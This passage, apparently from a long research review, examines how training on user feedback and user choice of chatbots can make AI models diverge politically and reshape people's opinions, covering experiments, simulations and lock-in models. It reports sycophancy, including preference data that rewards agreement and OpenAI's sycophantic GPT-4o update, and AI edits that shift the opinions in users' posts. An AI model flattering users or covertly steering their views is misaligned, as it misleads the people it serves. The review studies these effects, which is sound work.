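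The amount of training also matters. When the team trained on the data once instead of twice, at a third of the learning rate, divergence was only 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The larger figures show that opposed audiences can push two models apart, but not how far a company's ordinary updates would.

### Topics withheld from training

In the earlier example of a reward model with three features, feedback on immigration changed the reward for answers about gun law. Törnberg and colleagues looked for a similar effect in finished models by withholding each of four areas of politics from training in turn: foreign policy, government and the media, economic policy and welfare, and culture and immigration. For each area, they trained new pairs of models on 500 questions from outside it and tested them only on questions inside it. They repeated this five times and tested each pair with two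 prompt formats.

For Qwen, the effect carried over strongly to areas where neither copy had received any feedback. The copies differed on an average of 39.8% of questions with one format and 33.7% with the other, and the directional gap was positive in every run. The gap was about two-thirds as large as it was between copies trained on all four areas with one format, and more than four-fifths as large with the other.

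For Mistral, a consistent political difference carried over mainly to economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies often gave different answers, but which copy leaned towards the Democrats varied with the area and the format. The test also had only 8 questions on foreign policy, compared with 47 or 48 each on culture and immigration. Because the averages give the areas equal weight, each foreign-policy question counts about six times as much as one on culture or immigration.

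Other researchers have found the same kind of transfer by training models to imitate written answers. In an early report, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on ideological answers about one topic changed their answers on unrelated ones.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose. Right-leaning training moved its answers to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice, and left-leaning training moved them to the left. The shift extended to everyday subjects such as holiday plans and food. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

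Graham's team also put five of the training examples in a prompt instead of training on them. The model's answers moved in the same direction, but not as far. This suggests that the model already associated opinions on different topics and that training strengthened the association.

A model's answers on unrelated topics can change without a change in its ideology. After training on right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 gave more extreme answers to prompts about both hard-left and hard-right views. On a scale from 0 to 1, its extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left prompts and from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right ones. Part of the effect may have been a general readiness to give extreme answers.

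*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) gives a clearer case of models' political answers changing without splitting along political lines. One copy of Qwen2.5-32B learned to favour teams from coastal regions of the United States, and another learned to favour southern teams. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both changed their political answers, but they ended up similar to each other.

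Researchers partly know where in a model political training on one topic shifts its answers on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six topics, then compared the activity of individual neurons. About 4% of neurons differed strongly between the versions whatever the topic. When the team copied these neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved to the right across topics. Freezing the neurons during training reduced transfer between topics by 20% on average. Most of the transfer remained, so developers can't yet confine political feedback to one topic by freezing a few neurons.

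### More feedback, pooled feedback and personal answers

Törnberg and colleagues varied the amount of feedback given to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Divergence rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The users' opinions and the mix of parties stayed the same, so under the Bradley–Terry model the best-fitting reward gaps would have stayed the same. The extra users added comparisons, which gave the model more training steps in the same direction. Two models could keep moving apart for some time even if their audiences' opinions didn't change.

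The team then replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population, which extended pooling from the users of one model to the audiences of different models.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last row also provides a comparison missing from the main experiment, which had no pairs trained separately on the same mix of people. With full pooling, the two copies received different random draws from one population and still disagreed on about 6 of the 160 questions. Chance could therefore explain disagreement on around 4% of questions in this model.

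The 75% row is the most informative about present-day users. The two copies still took a quarter of their feedback from audiences whose share of Democrats differed by 80 points, so their overall feedback differed by the equivalent of about 20 points. Two models' audiences would differ by about this much if people sorted as they did in the paid choice task. In this row, the copies disagreed on 10% of questions rather than 32%. The team ran each condition only once, on one very small model, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

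Pooling feedback keeps two models similar, but a single model trained on it can still treat users differently. In another experiment, the team trained each of the three main models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with the user's party stated in every request. The team then asked each model the same test questions twice, once with the user identified as a Democrat and once as a Republican. Mistral changed its answer on about 19–24% of questions, and Qwen on only 3–4%. GPT-OSS's changes were less consistent.

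Mistral's copies diverged least under opposed feedback, and Qwen's diverged most. Perhaps a model that can tailor its answers to a stated identity is less likely to change them for everyone, but with one run per model, this is only a suggestion. Such tailoring would also have a drawback, even if it limits divergence, because two neighbours using the same chatbot could receive opposed answers without knowing it.

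Some deployed models already vary their answers in this way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking a question. GPT adapted its answers to users' politics, while Grok adapted to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to take a position for most users. It engaged more often with conservatives but didn't adopt their views. Gemma almost always refused. The differences show that developers can choose whether a model adapts to a user's politics, whatever feedback they collect.

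### Simulating the whole loop

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds to see what happens when choices and training affect each other repeatedly, which an experiment on a single round of training can't show. Every user and model has a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right). Half the users are spread around −0.4 and half around +0.4, and their positions never change. The models start close to 0, with small random differences.

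In each round, user i, at position x_i, chooses model m, at position z_m, with a probability proportional to

exp(−α|x_i − z_m| + ρ · same_im)

Here α measures how much political distance matters to users. The term same_im is 1 if user i chose model m in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so ρ measures the tendency to return. Each model then moves according to

z_m(t+1) = z_m(t) + η[f̄_m(t) − z_m(t)] − λz_m(t)

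The average feedback from the model's users, f̄_m, is their average position plus noise. The responsiveness η determines how far the model moves towards that average, and the regularisation λ pulls it back to 0. These letters have different meanings in earlier sections. In the main simulation, α is 4, ρ is 0, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

A simpler case shows when differences grow. Suppose there are only two models, at −0.1 and +0.1, and no noise. Half of the users are at −0.4 and half at +0.4. With α = 4, a user on the right chooses the right-hand model 69% of the time. The average position of that model's audience is 0.4 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 0.152, so the model moves to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.152 − 0.1) − 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.102. The other model moves the same distance to the left.

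| Case | Next position of the model at +0.1 | Where the two models settle |
|---|---|---|
| Own audience, α = 4 | 0.102 | ±0.26 |
| Own audience, α = 2 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Own audience, α = 4, λ raised to 0.05 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Same pooled feedback for both, α = 4 | 0.094 | 0 |

In the first row, the models move apart until each draws about 89% of its users from its own side, which is close to the 90/10 mix in the training experiment. In the other rows, the initial difference disappears.

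For small differences, the average position of a model's audience is about 0.4α times the position of the model itself. Differences grow if the pull of that audience outweighs the regularisation, which requires

α > (1 + λ/η) / 0.4

With the main simulation's values of η and λ, the threshold is 3. A more responsive model lowers it and stronger regularisation raises it, as the team also found in the full simulation. With λ at 0.05, the threshold is 5, which explains why stronger regularisation stops the spiral at α = 4.

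The full simulation produced similar results. With separate audiences, the models moved apart and their audiences became more segregated. The correlation between the models' initial and final positions was 0.974, so a model that happened to start slightly to the left usually ended well to the left, even though no company in the simulation had decided to give its model a political position.

Giving all the models the same pooled feedback suppressed the divergence. So did shuffling, in which users chose models as before but the simulation randomly reassigned their feedback among the models. Shuffling keeps the sorting of users and the overall range of feedback and removes only the link between a model and its own audience, so sorting alone isn't enough to separate the models.

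How close real markets are to the threshold depends on α, which the choice experiment doesn't measure directly. A given gap between the parties' choices could mean that people are very sensitive to small differences between models or moderately sensitive to larger ones. Under the team's two assumptions about the size of those differences, the 10.3-point gap implies an α of about 1 or 2, and the 19.9-point gap implies about 2 or 4. The main simulation uses 4, the only one of these values above the reduced case's threshold of 3.

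Habit could make up some of the difference. In the reduced case, if users choosing between equally appealing models returned to their previous one 71% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 2.1. But the choice gaps may also reflect the companies' reputations, which the formula would wrongly count as sensitivity to the models' answers. The team concludes that plausible values lie on both sides of the threshold and does not predict that AI markets will fragment.

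An earlier theoretical paper, *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), studies people who shift towards whichever service makes fewer errors for them, while each service retrains on its current users. It proves that in every stable outcome, each subgroup of people uses only one service. This sounds more definite than the result of Törnberg's simulation, probably because people in the 2022 model keep moving towards a better service until they have all switched, whereas in the simulation a slightly better match only makes someone slightly more likely to choose a model.

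### What links the experiments to real products

Deployed models already show large political differences, at least under some conditions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by Convovo, a research and design studio, of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers told two models to name one candidate in each race without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused the same direct question.

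Grok's preference for Republicans seems to have come largely from what it searched for and read, not from what it had learned in training, so user feedback is not the obvious cause. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that when the researchers turned off web search for 30 of the races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, but Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

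A company can also deliberately choose a political position for its product. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots, including two openly political ones, and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. But The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that a later version, Grok 4.3, gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. Researchers would need to know what feedback each company used and how the models' answers changed after each update to attribute a difference between two products to their audiences, and companies disclose little of this.

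Another weakness of Törnberg's experiment is its simulated raters, because human groups are less united than its parties. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of answers, and models trained on the preferences of different social groups still behaved differently. The ratings concerned qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, however, so they don't show that feedback from supporters of opposed parties would make models differ on policy.

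Nobody has directly tested the third part of the argument, that the differences feedback creates between models affect which one people choose next. The companion experiment used existing products, whose differences have many causes. Törnberg's team suggests letting people choose between the two trained copies without telling them which is which. If the average political gap is only a few points, users may not notice it.

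People do choose bots that match their politics when the difference is plain. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) let participants choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot for checking facts. It found that 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Liberals were therefore 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to choose the left-leaning bot, a far larger difference than the party gaps in the companion experiment. Three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so the two audiences would not have been symmetrical.

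A company's reputation can also attract different people from those its model's answers would attract. In a May 2026 poll, Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Yet in the Convovo study, OpenAI's model was the one that recommended Democrats. If Republicans moved to ChatGPT because they trusted the company, their feedback could pull its model towards the centre instead of further left. The spiral only happens if people choose models whose answers already suit them, and a poll about trust in companies doesn't show that they do.

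### Who sets the common target

If companies found their models drifting apart, pooling feedback would be the most direct way to stop it, but someone would have to decide whose feedback goes into the pool. In the Törnberg experiment, the common source was the whole population of an American survey. A pool built from actual users would give more weight to whichever group used chatbots more. In the reduced simulation, if 70% of users were on the left, the average feedback would be −0.16, so every model would drift left. Giving each side equal weight would set the target at 0, but each person on the right would then count more than twice as much as each person on the left.

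Regularising models towards a shared baseline raises the same question, since someone has to choose the baseline. Graham and colleagues found that even training on economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Whether the original model or the balanced answers were closer to neutral is a political judgement that measuring the distance between them doesn't settle.

Separate models also have advantages. A single common target can erase minority preferences, as earlier calculations showed, and people may resent having one company decide what all of them hear. The political economist Andrew Hall, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, says that offering models with different politics could lower the stakes and make people feel less coerced, but he worries that people would hear only what they already believe. *Emergent specialization* finds that several services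 retraining on their own users can serve people better overall than one service would. It measures success by how well each service suits its users, which leaves out any value in people sharing a source of information.

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) explores a remedy that doesn't require a common pool. Models also learn from competing models, so that they don't become useful only to their own audiences. For political questions, this could help a model represent views its own users seldom express. But companies may be reluctant to share data or help competitors, and they have commercial reasons to please their existing users. Törnberg and colleagues therefore suggest shared reference datasets and independent audits, possibly with government support. Whoever ran such a scheme would still have to decide whether to weight views by how common they are among users, by how common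 they are among citizens, or equally across opposed groups, and each choice could give the common model a different position.

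## How a trained model changes the opinions it learns from

In the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, users switched between models but never changed their political positions. Real users might change their views on a topic such as immigration after discussing it with a chatbot. If the company then trains its next version on those users' later reactions, the new version learns partly from opinions the earlier one helped to form.

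Researchers have made two opposing predictions about how a model trained on people's opinions will change those opinions. One is that a model shared by everyone will make opinions more alike and then keep them from changing. The other is that a model that agrees with each user will entrench existing groups. The predictions rest on different assumptions about the model's answers and who else people listen to.

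### A retrained system in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, add an AI system to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people stay partly attached to their first opinion. Their example is a platform that recommends videos, podcasts and articles. It predicts each person's opinion and shows them matching content, people discuss the issue with their friends, and the platform retrains on the opinions they end up with. Each round t has three steps:

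s_i(t) = (1 − γ) x_i* + γ f_i(t)

x_i(k+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) + (1 − λ_i) s_i(t)

f_i(t+1) = person i's opinion at the end of round t

Here x_i* is the opinion person i would hold without outside influence, f_i(t) is the platform's prediction, and γ, between 0 and 1, is people's susceptibility to the platform. Together these give s_i(t), the person's opinion at the start of the discussion. The second line is the standard Friedkin–Johnsen model with s_i(t) in place of the initial opinion, and k counts the steps of the discussion. The third line assumes that the platform measures opinions perfectly.

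If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and at least one person is somewhat attached to their initial opinion, the loop settles at a single end state. Wu's team proves that when people are equally open, equally susceptible and have the same number of contacts, a higher γ reduces the variance of opinions without changing the average. As γ approaches 1, everyone converges on one opinion, even though the original model would have left them disagreeing.

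In this model, the platform returns each person's latest opinion to them after their friends have moderated it, and adds no opinion of its own. The returned opinion gradually replaces the person's original one, which would otherwise limit how far they move. In the earlier two-person example with positive influence, the two start at ±1 and discussion shrinks any gap between them to 5/7 of its size, so the first person's final opinion a satisfies a = (5/7)[(1 − γ) + γa].

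| Influence between the two people | No platform (γ = 0) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | ±0.71 | ±0.56 | ±0.20 |
| None | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Opposing | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Repelling | ±1.67 | ±5 | Grows without limit |

Wu and her co-authors study only positive influence, and the other rows apply their loop to the cases from the section on negative influence. The loop repeats the effect that people have on each other in discussion, so it brings them together if they moderate each other and drives them apart if they repel each other. If they ignore each other, the platform confirms each person's existing opinion.

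When topics are linked, the platform can reduce disagreement on one topic and increase it on another. With positive influence and γ = 0.5, the two people's disagreement shrinks by about a fifth on topic 1 but grows by a tenth on topic 2. They end at ±0.139 on topic 2, compared with ±0.126 without the platform, because the platform also weakens their attachment to neutrality on that topic. At γ = 0.9, disagreement on both topics is smaller than it would be without the platform.

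A platform can also connect people who never meet. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* gives the example of a shopper who views five products and buys a laptop, so the site recommends that laptop to a stranger who views the same five. In the paper's model, a platform that observes only some people can predict that everyone else holds the observed group's average opinion. Someone who trusts the platform will then shift their opinion when the observed group's average does, even if they ignore all their friends.

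Wu's team simulated the loop on a network of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant, using their star ratings as original opinions. With γ = 1, the variance of opinions fell to almost zero under all four prediction methods. The friendships and starting opinions came from Yelp, but the equations generated the changes of opinion, so the simulation doesn't show that real users are this susceptible. The model also fits a recommender, or a chatbot that stores information about each user, better than it fits ordinary RLHF, where a single reward model doesn't estimate each person's opinion.

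### An AI model between people

AI models also rewrite what people say to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The edits shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Automated classifiers scored the posts, so some of the measured shift could come from the classifiers' errors.

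To see how such edits might spread, the team put a fixed AI model between people in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), friends perceive an opinion x as

m x + (1 − m) ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and m is the weight on what the person actually thinks. If the average opinion is 0.4, ν is 0.7 and m is 0.9, a single edit moves the average post by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. People who read the edited posts then adjust their own opinions, and the AI edits what they write next.

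When everyone has the same openness λ and all influence is mutual and equal, the final shift in average opinion is λ/(1 − λm) times the shift from a single edit. With m = 0.9, this factor is 0.91 for λ = 0.5 and 4.7 for λ = 0.9. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the AI to edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. The simulations assume that readers take edited posts at face value.

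Unlike Wu's platform, this AI pulls people towards a particular position, so it can shift the average opinion as well as the spread. Tsirtsis and colleagues don't retrain the AI, but a company that trained on the resulting posts or judgements would be treating opinions its own model had shifted as independent evidence of what people think.

A model's influence on opinions can also come from its instructions rather than from feedback. Researchers reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add context, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary, they could no longer distinguish the bias from zero.

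### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the feedback loop between people and AI could make a whole population confident in a false belief. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity by making their own noisy measurements and consulting an AI that learns from everyone's current beliefs. They mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

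There are N − 1 people and one AI. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight a, and each person gives the AI's confidence a weight h. The population locks in when

(N − 1) · a · h > 1

Suppose the AI gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the AI the same weight. If each person's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each person's then rises by another 20 × 0.2 = 4. Confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With weights of 0.05, a one-unit rise comes back to each person as only 0.25 units, and the population eventually finds the truth.

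The threshold looks easy to cross because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. In a reward model fitted in the usual way, the reward gap depends on the share of people who choose an answer and doesn't grow just because more people agree. If the AI's weights on all the people added up to 1, the condition would become h > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows.

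They also suggest that personalising models would merely replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. Under their formula, though, personalisation would make lock-in harder. With one person and one AI, N − 1 is 1, so a × h must exceed 1, whereas with 100 people it is enough for a and h each to be just above 0.1.

The team then simulated the loop with 100 agents, each run on GPT-4.1 Nano and holding opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" run on the same model read all the agents' opinions and gave them a combined view. The agents then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. The agents began in two camps on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg's failure to retire had ruined her legacy. After 200 rounds, nearly all were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also converged near one end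 of the scale on the other three topics.

Unlike repeated averaging, this outcome removes polarisation without moderating opinions. But the researchers told the agents to defer to the authority, and every agent used the same underlying model, so the simulation provides little evidence of how readily people would follow.

Qiu's team looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since a new version might have learned from more recent users. On the main measure, the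 trend turned downwards at all three switches.

The evidence that feedback caused these changes is weak. The method assumes that nothing else affecting the trend changed abruptly at the same time, and the team acknowledges it doesn't know why the drops occurred. A new version might have been better at some tasks and attracted more requests for them. When the team followed individual heavy users and controlled for other factors, all six versions of the analysis estimated a loss of variety, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

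The measure also records which subjects people write about, not which side they take. If two camps started writing only about abortion, the measured variety would fall even though they disagreed as much as before. A fall could therefore mean either that people are converging or that they are dividing over fewer issues.

### Agreement with each user

A model that agrees with each of its users can confirm opposing opinions. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for its source in three public datasets of human choices. These were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF); Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers that usually come from different models; and Community Alignment, which comes from Meta, where the study's authors also worked.

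A language model graded how far each answer agreed with claims in the user's message, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. When judging whether agreement was inappropriate in a separate set of 299 examples, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table compares the answers people preferred with those they rejected.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference |
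|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this preference is reasonable, because people should prefer an answer that accepts a correct claim. On valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. People's choices when the user is wrong are a better test. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and +3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the general claim that people reward flattery, and that the result depends on who judges and what the developer asks them to do.

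Training can enlarge this modest preference, as it did the small lead in the 60/40 case. Excluding ties, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. If agreement were the only difference between two answers and the reference model were neutral, a model trained with β = 0.1 would give the more agreeable answer 97% of the time after training on HH-RLHF and 73% after Community Alignment. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures don't predict any model's behaviour.

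Pooling feedback from opposed camps can also teach a reward model to favour agreement with the user. Suppose half of users lean left and half lean right, and everyone has a reward gap of 2 in favour of the answer on their own side. As before, a reward model that considers only the answer's politics learns a gap of zero, because the two camps' preferences cancel out. But users in both camps choose the answer that agrees with them 88% of the time, so if their requests reveal their side, the reward model can learn a gap of 2 in favour of agreement. A single chatbot trained with this reward model would then give the two camps opposite answers.

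OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing within days, showed how user ratings can make a model more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

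Information about the user can also make models more agreeable after training. Bhattacharjee's team tested 14 models on messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from having personal context, even when it is about someone else.

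### Whether people's opinions move

Both predictions require people to change their opinions or become more confident in them. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tested how people and chatbots influence each other, using 266 participants and 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants reported their opinions before and after either reading a fixed statement, debating a standard chatbot that took a position, or debating one that also had personal information about them.

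Participants' opinions barely changed, and the gap between them and the chatbot narrowed mostly because the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Personal information increased the movement on both sides, and either side was most likely to shift when participants told a personal story.

The chatbot changed its answers within a conversation, without any retraining, so the experiment covers only part of the loop. It also can't show whether small effects add up over months of use. But it suggests that the immediate risk in a debate on a contested topic is that the chatbot repeats people's own opinions back to them, which would keep existing divisions in place.

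Other studies have found larger effects on people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. It also cites Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. The difference may be due to the subject matter, since conspiracy theories involve factual claims that evidence can undermine, while many of Jiang's topics depend on values.

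Giving feedback could change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A labeller with no settled view on two answers might therefore form one by picking between them, which would make their later choices look more consistent. Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should judge an AI model partly by how it changes people's preferences. A rise in approval after an update doesn't show whether preferences changed, because the model may have improved or users may have come to like what it already did.

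### When norms change and the model remembers

Lock-in could also happen without anyone adopting a false belief, if models hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Leaving out random changes and the pull of a person's neighbours, the model is

M(t+1) = (1 − u) M(t) + u V(t)

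V(t+1) = V(t) + a[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

V stands for the person's values and M for the assistant's estimate of them. E is the set of values best suited to current conditions, which may drift or change suddenly. The assistant updates its estimate at speed u and pulls the person towards it with strength a, and the person learns from experience at speed w. (The letter a no longer stands for the AI's trust in people.)

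In these equations, if E moves by v in each step and everyone in a group holds the same values, those values lag behind the group's circumstances by a constant v(1 + a/u)/w. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with a = 0.3 raises the lag to 0.4 if it updates slowly (u = 0.1), but only to 0.16 if it updates quickly (u = 0.5). Tomašev and colleagues therefore warn against a fixed strength of alignment and favour assistants that adapt.

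People in the full model use the assistant more when its estimate matches their values, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. The researchers call the result a trust trap, because a person and an assistant can keep agreeing while both fail to keep up with their circumstances. The model rests on the assumption that some values suit the circumstances best, which is easier to accept for the etiquette of a new technology than for abortion, where opposing sides disagree about what would count as adapting.

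The assistant's memory also affects division. Wu's platform returns only the latest opinions, which weakens people's attachment to their original ones. An assistant with a long memory pulls people back towards their past values. Two groups that influence each other positively would therefore converge more slowly, but would still converge eventually if nothing else kept them apart.

### Conditions for convergence and division

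Convergence is most likely when a model gives everyone similar answers and people trust it but also listen to people who disagree with them. Those answers need not be moderate, as the simulation of the Ginsburg debate showed. Division is more likely to last when the model adapts to what users reveal about themselves and each camp has little contact with the other. It grows only if something also pushes people towards the extremes, such as repulsion between camps or a system that benefits from strong opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reports an earlier model of such a system, in which recommending content similar to what a user already liked made opinions more extreme, and extreme opinions increased engagement.

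There is little direct evidence about mixed groups of people and AI models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) mentions experiments by Gaubert and colleagues (2026) on how opinions spread, which showed preliminary signs that networks of people and AI models ended up less polarised. It also cites Glickman and Sharot (2025), who found that interacting with AI amplified small initial biases in people's judgements. These findings are compatible, because a group can become less divided while its average moves further from where it began.

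One chatbot could produce both outcomes on different subjects. Users who ask about something on which they have no view, or don't reveal one, may all get much the same answer, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way on values. But some models adapt when users state a political identity, and such a model might carry the division to new topics. Someone who has made their opinion on immigration clear could ask about gun law without having thought much about it, and get the answer that people on their side usually prefer. If they accepted it, their opinions on the two topics would become linked, and the next round of feedback would contain a slightly sharper preference cluster. None of the experiments described here tested this, and Jiang's result suggests that people with settled views would hardly move. People without settled views could be influenced more, and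 their choices also enter the feedback.
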